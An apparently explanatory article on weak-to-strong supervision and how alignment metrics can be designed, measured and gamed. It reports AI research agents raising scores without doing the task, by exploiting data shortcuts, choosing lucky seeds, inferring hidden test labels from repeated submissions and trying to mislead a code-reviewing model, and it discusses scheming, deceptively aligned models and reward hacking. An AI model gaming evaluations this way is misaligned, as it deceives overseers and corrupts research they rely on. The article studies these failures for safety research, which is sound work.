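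Each projection keeps only part of a list of labels for a set of items. P_w keeps the part that the weak model could reproduce from its main features, and I − P_w keeps the rest. P_s keeps the part that the strong model could reproduce from its own main features. Together, I − P_w and P_s pick out the part that the strong model can learn but the weak model cannot. The strong model would have learned this part from true labels, but weak labels leave it out.

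Xue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, applying P_s(I − P_w) to the true labels gives the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's. To avoid needing the true labels, they use the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) could stretch any list of labels, which they can calculate from the two models' activations on unlabelled items. The square of this factor, multiplied by the average squared label, gives an approximate upper limit on the average squared difference.

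One example connects this measure to misfit. The strong model's one main feature is exactly the right answer, and the weak model's shares 60 per cent of its variance with the right answer. If the true values have a variance of 1, the supervisor's error is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16. The label-free limit is 0.4, which is correct but loose. On new items the misfit is 0.24, which is exactly the improvement. But on the training items the misfit is almost zero, because the student also has many noisy minor features that let it fit the weak labels there without affecting its answers on new items. A researcher who measured misfit on the training data would wrongly conclude that the student had only copied its supervisor.

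The researchers then tested how well the measure predicts student error in three settings. In each, they kept the strong model fixed and varied the supervisor.

| Task | Strong model | Supervisors | Part of the strong model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical properties of molecules (3 datasets) | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Final linear layer |
| Ethics questions (2 datasets) | NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into lists of numbers | 22 similar but weaker models | Final linear layer |
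| Science questions, product reviews and everyday situations | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

The rank correlation between the measure and the student's error was strong in all three settings. The third result is the most impressive because training changed the whole model, whereas the theory assumes fixed features. The measure also reflected that some smaller molecular models were better supervisors than larger ones, probably because they had been pretrained for longer.

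The predictions still depended partly on true labels. The measure has settings that determine which features count as main ones and how strongly to discount weak ones. For the language models, Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations of settings on each dataset and reported the best, which they could identify only by using true labels. This probably made the correlations look somewhat stronger, but even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6.

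The measure also doesn't depend on the task. Its value for the garden centre's pots would be the same whether the manager wanted them sorted by light or by how well they sell as gifts, even if his labels were much better for one than the other. It can help rank supervisors for a given strong model, but it doesn't estimate a student's accuracy or show which concept the student learned. It can't be calculated for a human supervisor, because nobody has a list of a person's internal features. Researchers would have to substitute a model for the person, then check that it made similar mistakes.

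A second theory based on representations seems to give the opposite advice. Xue and colleagues want the weak model to cover as much as possible of what the strong model can represent. But in the analysis by Dong and colleagues, overlap between the two models' features is harmful. With N weak labels, the error that the student inherits is proportional to

overlap + (strong dimensions / N) × (weak dimensions − overlap)

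Suppose the strong student uses 100 feature dimensions, the weak supervisor uses 200, and there are 1,000 weak labels. If the supervisor's error is 200, the student's error on the same scale is 101 when the models share 90 dimensions and 29 when they share 10.

The two results are compatible because they concern different errors. Dong and colleagues assume that both models can represent the task well, so the supervisor's mistakes are only noise. Xue and colleagues focus on errors that arise from what the weak model can't represent at all. Overlap reduces these errors but passes on the noise. To decide whether overlap is a good sign, a researcher would need to know which kind of error is more common, which is hard to find out without true labels.

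### Consistent answers to the wrong question

Researchers can check a model's answers for consistency without true labels or access to the supervisor. They can ask the model whether a statement and its negation are each true, or rephrase a question and see whether the answer changes. If a model prefers response A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C.

If a student model accepts both a statement and its negation, or rejects both, one of the two answers must be wrong. A student that does this on 80 of 1,000 pairs has therefore made at least 80 mistakes in 2,000 answers. But a student with no contradictions could still get every answer wrong.

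The most worrying case is a student that predicts what its supervisor would say. A botanist who predicts the manager's tags might give a dark-leaved plant that needs sun a 90 per cent chance of "shade" and a 10 per cent chance of "sun". These add up to 100, as they would if she were judging the plant itself. Consistency checks might expose her if the manager often contradicted himself and she reproduced his contradictions, but they would miss her if he applied his colour rule every time.

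Human labels can be consistent but inaccurate. In the blog-post experiment by Wen and colleagues, the labels never contradicted one another, but only 60 per cent of those on the test set were right.

Naturalness has a similar weakness. Burns and colleagues suggest measuring it by how well a simple linear classifier can read the concept from a model's activations. On some of their language tasks, fine-tuning the strong model on weak labels made the intended concept easier to read, raising the classifiers' average accuracy from 72 to 78 per cent. But they trained and tested these classifiers with true labels. Without true labels, a researcher can find out which concepts are natural to a model but not whether the intended one is among them.

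Canavan and colleagues show that methods can easily detect a concept other than the intended one. In one test, each statement had two unrelated labels, one for whether it was factually correct and one for its political leaning, and the prompt specified which to predict. Most methods found the political leaning even when the prompt specified correctness. With online comments, methods tended to detect toxicity when the prompt specified other kinds of incivility. In a third test, methods became worse at picking the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem when the prompt included a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random.

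One of the methods they tested, contrast-consistent search, trains a linear probe to give confident and opposite scores to contradictory statements. The probe can separate statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Canavan and colleagues treated as true whichever group gave the better score against the true labels, so the method still needed a very small amount of information from those labels.

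Two remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. One combined several unsupervised predictors, in the hope that at least one had found the right concept. The other used true labels from an easier task to rule out irrelevant concepts.

### What a few true labels can settle

Better label-free measures may narrow these uncertainties, but Li and Cai prove that such measures can't always remove them. They construct two situations that have the same unlabelled items, supervisors and students, and differ only in the true answers. There are two supervisors, and training on the first one's labels makes the student's squared error 3 lower than the supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other, although the misfit is 1 in both. Any method that uses no true labels will be wrong about whether the student improved at least half the time in at least one of the two situations.

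The encouraging part of their analysis is that a small number of true labels can go a long way. Suppose a developer uses them to decide how much weight to give each of several supervisors. The student's expected extra error, compared with the best possible weighting, is at most

v × (number of supervisors − 1) / number of true labels

where v is an upper limit on the average squared label. With five supervisors, 100 true labels and v = 1, the limit is 0.04. It doesn't depend on how many features the student has, so a large student needs no more labels than a small one. The result covers only squared error and students that learn in a linear way, and all the experiments are simulations.

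Where experts can check a few hundred answers, developers could use misfit and representation measures to help choose supervisors, and use the checked answers to test whether the measures work. Where nobody can check any answers, developers could calibrate the measures on similar tasks with known answers. This assumes that the relationship between measure and error stays the same on the harder task, an extrapolation that weak-to-strong training also requires. Consistency checks don't need this assumption, because a contradiction is a mistake on any task.

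The checked answers also need to cover rare and hard items. If one kind of item makes up 1 per cent of the data, a random sample of 100 labelled items has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. If experts can check only the easier items, more of their labels will not cover the hard ones.

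## What happens when the score itself is optimised

A few hundred true labels can help a developer choose between supervisors. A service that scores any number of attempts against true labels lets a developer search through far more methods, but some of those methods may raise the score without improving the student. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues gave AI agents such a service and asked them to find training methods with a higher PGR.

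### From 0.23 to 0.97

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Each could write code, train models and run experiments in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and they shared findings and code. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot responses.

The researchers kept the true labels out of the sandboxes. To test a method, an agent trained a student, submitted its predictions for the test items and received a PGR. It could do this any number of times. Some test items came from the same datasets as the training data and others from two other datasets, so the score partly reflected performance on unfamiliar material.

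The two researchers, who also co-wrote the study, reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days by tuning four published approaches: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, training without weak labels, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112 hours, about a seventh as many.

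Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. A second team of nine without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic, this team still reached almost three times the human result.

### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, corrects the weak labels before the student trains on them:

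1. Ask the untrained strong model which response is better, using several prompts and showing the two responses in both orders. This gives a first estimate of the probability that each response is the better one.
2. For each pair, record how confident the supervisor was, how confident the strong model was, how much its answer varied between prompts, and whether the two models agreed.
3. Use these features to estimate how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of pair. This step needs no true labels, because it looks for the reliabilities that make the observed weak labels most probable.
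4. Combine the strong model's estimate with the weak label, using Bayes' rule, to get a corrected probability.
5. Train the student on the corrected probabilities, use its predictions to improve the reliability estimates, and correct the labels again. This cycle runs twice.

Suppose the untrained strong model gives response A an 80 per cent chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time on such pairs, the corrected probability for A is

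(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

so the student still learns to prefer A. If the supervisor is right 90 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 0.31 and the student learns to prefer B.

The method therefore works only if the strong model's untrained preferences are informative. When they are close to 50 per cent, the corrected labels are little more than the weak labels with a reliability estimate.

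### Other tasks and a production model

Wen and colleagues then applied two methods that the agents had developed on chat responses to judging mathematical solutions and computer programs, retuning only the settings. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. This method relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

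The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset on the helpfulness of chat responses. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this was the agents' most effective method, but the more detailed post identifies it as the label-correcting method above, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial is therefore little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

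Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because the model's untrained preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it only to choose between A and B in a single token, and they suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. They also report the gain in points rather than as a PGR, so it is unclear how much room there was for improvement. One trial cannot show that the method fails on large models, but a PGR of 0.78 with a four-billion-parameter student did not guarantee a useful gain on a production model.

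### Raising the score without doing the task

The agents also found several ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with weak supervision.

Agents found shortcuts in the data. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem tended to be right, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student pick that answer. In the coding task, the programs came from several language models, and an agent worked out how to group them by the model that had written them and which groups were more often correct.

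The student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, but agents wrote tests, ran the programs and used the results as labels.

**Lucky seeds.** Agents trained many students that differed only in their random seed and kept the one with the highest score.

Each score from the scoring service depended on the true labels, so an agent could learn some of those labels by comparing the scores of slightly different submissions. Agents did this for the items they were least sure about.

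A student trained on the results of running code might be very good at judging programs, but its PGR would not be evidence about weak supervision, because the labels came from neither the supervisor nor the student's own knowledge.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries like these. Wen and colleagues had also chosen the chat task for the main search because it was harder to game. But none of them had predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

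Other researchers now build tasks to measure this behaviour. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants an optional shortcut in each of its machine-learning tasks. Using the shortcut raises the public test score but makes performance on held-out data collapse, so the difference between the two scores indicates whether a gain is real. *SpecBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison for long coding projects. Stronger and weaker models both scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the held-out tests. The strongest models had a smaller gap between the two scores, but it did not disappear.

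### A test set that becomes a validation set

Researchers normally use a validation set to choose between methods and a test set to measure the chosen method once. If an agent can score unlimited attempts on the test set and keep the best, it is using the test set to choose. The winning score is then too high on average, even if the agent never tries to cheat.

Suppose an agent trains 100 students with the same method, each with a true PGR of 0.50. If noise in the test gives each score a standard deviation of 0.05, the best student will score about 0.63 on average. That student would score about 0.50 on fresh test items. In the most extreme case Wen and colleagues saw, an agent picked the model with the best seed, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

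Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks.

The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result of a long search on one set of test items. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence that the method works, since the agents had not developed it on that task. However, the researchers did retune its settings there.

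Testing on items from different datasets did not solve the problem either. The mathematics items came from AIME, a school competition, and the code items were harder than the training problems. Methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well, presumably because the patterns were still there, as the most common answer can be right on competition problems too.

The garden centre could have the same problem. If its grower ships shade plants in black pots and sun plants in brown ones, the botanist could sort them perfectly by pot colour without looking at a leaf. Testing her at another branch would not reveal this if that branch uses the same grower. An out-of-distribution test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there, which is also why a conflict test is informative.

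### Ten alignment failures

A follow-up from August 2026 used agents to reduce bad behaviour directly, without a weak supervisor. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten problems that existing benchmarks can measure:

- sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong)
- compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards)
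- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or other data)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each problem, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to perfect performance that training closes:

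safety headroom closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of its headroom. The formula resembles PGR, but both reference points differ. The floor is the same model's untrained score, as in the supervision gap recovered, and the ceiling is a perfect score, so a poor training run can't lower it. But the model may be unable to reach a perfect score, so a low result could reflect either a poor method or a limited model.

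The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this score over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 50 per cent of the headroom on two benchmarks and 2 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 34 per cent, but the geometric mean is 17 per cent. If a method closes none of the headroom on even one benchmark, its geometric mean is zero.

Chen and colleagues also closed some loopholes from the April study. Agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never saw the test items. Before training, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

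The improvements carried over to other tests. For all ten problems, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw. The researchers then used the held-out results to choose one of the leading methods for each problem and tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

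Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71 per cent of the headroom on that benchmark, but −12 and 2 per cent on the two others from the usual set. Similarly, three teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on the benchmarks they had not optimised for.

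### When a higher score stops helping

For two of the problems, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Petri's judge, also an AI model, scores behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
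| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. From there to the top, the audit score hardly changed for prompt injection and did not improve for deception. The method near the bottom had a slightly positive benchmark score for deception, but its model behaved worse in the audit than the untrained model.

The benchmarks may have stopped measuring anything that matters in the audit, or such small models may have had little room left to improve. Chen and colleagues also suggest that returns may be steady but look flat on this scale. Four methods for each of two problems are too few to tell these explanations apart.

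An agent can also make a model look safer by making it refuse more. In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten problems at once in GLM-4-32B, using a version of the same score based on Petri audits. The best acceptable method scored 21.6. Another method scored 48.0 and made the model look safer on nine of the ten problems, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused harmless requests more often than before training. Of the 73 methods they rejected, 69 failed this refusal check.

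The checks can miss less obvious harms. All ten methods reported in the main experiments made their model worse at following precise instructions, and five lowered its score on this skill by 9.5 to 12 points. The check on general abilities used only 200 items for this skill, so it would reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the model reviewing their code. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. This is much more reassuring than the April study, but the count includes only detected cheating, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying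 hard to hide it.

### Human researchers and a stronger model

For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours for each method. On all seven problems, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human method, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

However, the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods for each problem and keep the best score. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison and that choosing the best of so many noisy scores favours the agents. The result is better evidence that agents can cheaply produce promising methods than that their ideas are better than the researchers'. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas made no clear difference to the agents' results.

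The last experiment is closer to the situation that weak-to-strong research is meant to prepare for. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, starting from an early version that had not had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create only training data, not new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

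That is impressive for so little data, but the two models differed little in ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scores 158. The alignment score came from the Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising, so this result lacks the independent test that the main experiments had. It also covers only the ten chosen problems, so a model at 65 per cent could still differ from the released one in ways nobody measured.

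### Errors that pass review

In both studies, the agents had a score to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the most important parts of alignment research have no such score. Someone has to judge whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a larger one, or whether a collection of results is enough to call a new model safe. Experts disagree about such questions, and their judgement can be systematically wrong.

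Their argument applies even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research. If developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Later experiments expose such errors in many fields, but in alignment an error might come to light only after a developer has released a dangerous model.

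Combining results is also difficult because studies can share errors. Suppose ten studies all find a model safe, and each has a 30 per cent chance of reaching that conclusion about an unsafe model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong about an unsafe model is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and they would all find the model safe if it were false, the chance is at least 10 per cent. Agents that share training data and weights are likely to share assumptions.

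Bowkis and colleagues mention PGR as a metric that people designed and agents now optimise. They expect that agents will eventually design such metrics themselves. A flaw in one of those metrics could then affect all the research that relies on it.

Chen and colleagues reply that their work avoids this danger because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine whether a method works. They accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. An online version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, makes the stronger claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides. The paper's wording is more accurate because fallible judgement still affects the result. People chose the benchmarks after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each, and AI judges score some of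 the benchmarks.

Anthropic's April post suggests instead that if agents find weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects, developers could use them to train better agents for research that is hard to check. But for Bowkis and colleagues this leads back to the original problem, because developers can't measure whether the training has carried over to a task if nobody can evaluate the results. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, adds that alignment research may have few tasks where researchers can safely find out whether an answer was right.

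The April study gives some support to both sides. People recognised the agents' tricks once they looked, which is encouraging. But they failed to predict any of them, even with an answer key and a precisely defined task.

### Training an assistant on a weakly supervised reward model

Burns and colleagues never trained an assistant on their weakly supervised student reward models, so they left open whether such a reward model would remain reliable once another model was trained to score highly on it.

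A reward model can have high accuracy on a test set and still fail when responses are optimised against it. Suppose 1 per cent of an assistant's responses contain a confident falsehood, and the reward model scores these responses above all others. Only about 2 per cent of random test pairs include such a response, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. But if the developer generates 100 responses to each request and keeps the one with the highest reward, there is a 63 per cent chance that it contains such a falsehood. Reinforcement learning can also make these responses more common.

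As optimisation against a reward model continues, the reward keeps rising while true quality levels off and eventually falls, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). This is called reward overoptimisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains how Gao and colleagues measured it in 2023. They optimised responses against one reward model and compared its scores with those of a separate reference model. The gap shows how far the responses exploit the first model's flaws. The survey also cites reward models that judged responses more accurately when they reasoned first. Their advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers used them to train another model.

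*CriticHack* (2026), for example, examines reward models that score a robot's work from images. It finds one whose overall test results did not reveal its weakness on the cases that optimisation made more common.

These findings concern reward models in general. A weakly supervised one may be at greater risk, because it can inherit its supervisor's systematic mistakes, which an assistant can learn to exploit. Wen, Ankner and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They trained a reward model without human labels, and an assistant trained with it scored as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade labels. But that reward model had no weak supervisor whose mistakes it could copy, and the scores came from another reward model.

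The latest evidence on weakly supervised reward models is indirect. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained them on one set of preference data and tested them on others about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. This is relevant because an assistant in training also produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from. They compared student and supervisor on each dataset:

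transfer gain = student accuracy on the new dataset − supervisor accuracy on the new dataset

They then subtracted any amount by which the student fell below its supervisor on the original dataset, to get a net transfer score.

Students often did well on the original data and poorly elsewhere. One Qwen student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537 per cent on the original data, which is possible only when the supervisor's and ceiling's scores are close, but its net transfer score on another harmlessness dataset was −0.39 points.

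Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels shifts the student's internal representations towards features specific to one dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its representations move too far from the pretrained model's. It came first or tied for first in 41 of 60 comparisons of gains and transfer. But a Qwen student trained with ANCHOR on one helpfulness dataset had a net transfer score of −2.61 on another, although it beat its supervisor on the first.

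Le and colleagues tested only how accurately these models judge existing responses. Testing what happens when the score is optimised would require training an assistant against a weakly supervised reward model and checking its responses against true labels as the reward rises. No such experiment appears to have been published.

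## How an alignment metric should be designed

Researchers disagree about whether a high PGR would count as progress on alignment, even if nobody had gamed it and every reference point were sound. A better metric has to account for what each side thinks is missing.

### Elicitation as alignment

Burns and colleagues think a large part of aligning a strong model is eliciting what it already knows. They list judgements worth eliciting from a model more capable than people: whether an action endangers human life, whether a statement is true, whether behaviour follows an instruction faithfully, and whether code is safe to run. If these judgements were robust enough, developers could turn them into a reward model and train assistants with it. If not, people could still consult the model manually and use its answers to look for a more robust method.

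This approach is attractive because nobody has to define honesty or safety, provided the strong model already has the concept. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike describes the goal as eliciting the model's abilities as if developers could train it on true labels, so a PGR of 1 would meet that goal.

Burns and colleagues hope to use such methods to align the first model that can automate alignment research, which would then work out how to align far more capable ones. They list the assumptions behind this plan:

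- Models that have only been pretrained are not deceptively aligned, meaning that they don't hide goals of their own by behaving well in training.
- The elicited concepts remain reliable when developers optimise against them, or the plan needs only a little optimisation.
- Concepts such as honesty are natural to future models, in a form that people would endorse if they understood everything the model does.
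- Progress is gradual enough for people to make use of somewhat superhuman models before much more capable ones arrive.
- Moderately superhuman models are good enough to solve the rest of the problem.
- Nobody has to settle hard philosophical questions about human values first.

They don't treat these assumptions as true by default, and PGR can test very few of them. A high PGR suggests that a concept is natural to today's models. It provides no evidence against deception, because a model that hid its goals would have good reason to score well. One objection to the assumption about human values is that a model doing alignment research may have to answer the philosophical questions itself, and people might not be able to tell whether it had answered them well.

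Burns and colleagues suggest that weak supervision of moderately superhuman models might have to bridge a gap of roughly four factors of ten (10,000 times) in effective computing power at most. Leike guesses that naive finetuning might cover one factor of ten and that the relative ease of checking work, compared with doing it, might cover another one or two. That would leave one or two for other oversight methods. He calls these figures illustrative, but they suggest that researchers should report how PGR changes as the gap between supervisor and student widens, since a single pair of models can't show how large a gap a method can bridge.

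### A test bed for oversight

Other researchers see the weak-to-strong experiment as a simulation of the problem people face when they supervise a system more capable than themselves. Any method can be tried in the simulation, so they think it is a mistake to call weak-to-strong generalisation an alignment method. They also ask why a developer would want a weak model's labels if the strong model has no hidden goals, since the strong model could produce the labels itself. The results of ICM, which trains a model on its own labels, make this question hard to dismiss.

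Ansh Radhakrishnan takes a similar view in a post on the Alignment Forum, arguing that researchers should freely combine scalable oversight with weak-to-strong methods and evaluate both in the same way. Scalable oversight makes the supervisor stronger, for example by giving people AI-written critiques, while weak-to-strong methods change what the student learns from a given supervisor. To combine them, human raters could ask the model to criticise both responses before choosing one, and the developer could train a reward model only on the choices the raters made confidently.

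Radhakrishnan would evaluate each method under two assumptions. If the model isn't scheming (secretly working against its developers), an ordinary sandwiching experiment is enough. If it might be scheming, a "red team" prepares copies of the model that try to defeat the method, and a "blue team" has to show that the method still works on those copies. Radhakrishnan sees no clear way to become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on scheming models. A comment on Radhakrishnan's post predicts that none of them will pass this kind of test, although some scalable oversight methods will. The test may be too strict for weak-to-strong methods that read a model's internal activations, because the red team would have to be free to alter those activations, probably more than a real scheming model could.

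The best argument against treating PGR as an alignment score is that it is measured only on questions with known answers. Leike expects superhuman models to understand when people are relying on answers they can't check, and he calls this a natural point for models to turn on them. A model that would do so could have the same PGR as one that never would, however many test items the researchers used.

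Elicitation still matters under this argument. If people can't check a model's work, they need some way to bring out its full ability, and PGR measures how well a method does this. It doesn't measure whether the model will keep using its ability as intended.

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike says that researchers can measure weak-to-strong progress with PGR, but he relies on automated auditing for production models. In these audits, an AI agent puts the model in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model then judges the result. Leike considers this very imperfect but the best alignment metric so far. He also warns that it works partly because people can still read and understand what models produce. If they no longer could, he expects alignment work would feel like raising a score that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

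### Safety scores that follow capability

A score can also improve just because models have become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting such an improvement as progress on safety. To find out which benchmarks make this easy, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They gave each model a single capability score, using principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

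| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages, used in oversight research | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving responses that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions, used in oversight research | 0.78 |
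| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability, so a developer could raise those scores just by training a larger model. ETHICS and the sycophancy test correlate with capability in opposite directions, perhaps because ETHICS measures a model's knowledge of right and wrong while the sycophancy test measures its behavior. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction cautiously and recommend measuring the correlation for every new benchmark instead of guessing it.

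One objection is that some safety properties ought to improve with capability. A model that knows more should repeat fewer misconceptions, and its TruthfulQA score should reflect this. adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) accept this point in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the same study, and say the ideal would be training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. But they argue that if larger models will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on something else.

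A reader of the post raised a different difficulty, which is that more capable models also tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so the correlation may reflect developers' past practice more than the benchmark. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing models with more safety training. In reply, adamk agreed that the figures depend on the choice of models and don't establish a cause.

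*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) offers some evidence of this difficulty. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for misalignment and 0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks. Models from different organisations could have similar capability scores but different safety scores. The study covers only a few models from each organisation and makes no causal claim, but its results are what one would expect if developers' choices matter a good deal.

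Other recent work also finds no single relationship between capability and safety. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, more capable models generally behaved more safely but were still not reliably safe. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak relationship between capability and unsafe tendencies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top for both. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The stakes can even reverse a ranking. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

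A high correlation is therefore a reason to compare the same model with and without a safety method before crediting the method with an improvement, but not a reason to discard the benchmark.

### How much capability PGR removes

PGR already includes part of this comparison, because the student and the ceiling start as the same pretrained model. Suppose a supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90. With the same supervisor, a more capable student scores 79 and its ceiling is 98. The student's accuracy is four points higher, but PGR is 0.5 in both cases.

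Capability still affects PGR. In the original study, PGR rose with student size on language tasks and fell with it on chess puzzles. Researchers could apply the test from *Safetywashing* to PGR by keeping the supervisor and training method fixed, trying students of different ability, and reporting the correlation between ability and PGR. PGR is also limited by what the underlying task measures. On TruthfulQA, a PGR of 0.9 would mean that the student had recovered most of its ability to answer those questions, but it would not show that the student is honest.

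Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep using controls of this kind. Early work on how well image models handle corrupted images proposed metrics that adjusted for general ability, but later papers moved away from them. Something similar could happen to PGR. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* had already moved it to an appendix in 2024, though for understandable reasons.

They would rather use measures that don't reward capability in the first place, and they illustrate this with calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and what turned out to be true. Lower is better. For a model that is equally confident in all its answers to yes-or-no questions, it comes to

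Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose one model is always 99 per cent confident and is right 90 per cent of the time, while another is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time. The second model is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.24 is worse than the overconfident model's score of about 0.10, because the first model is more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and calibration error alone.

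A conflict test has some of the same advantage. A more capable student that has learned the wrong rule will apply it more precisely, so it will score lower on conflict items.

### Whether honesty pays

All these measures describe a model after training. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, instead measure whether an oversight method would reward a model for telling the truth. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, considers a question with two possible answers. A stronger model, the agent, argues for one of them and is rewarded according to how far the judge believes it. The researchers run this once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. They then calculate

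agent score difference = log(belief in the true answer when the agent argues for it) − log(belief in the false answer when the agent argues for it)

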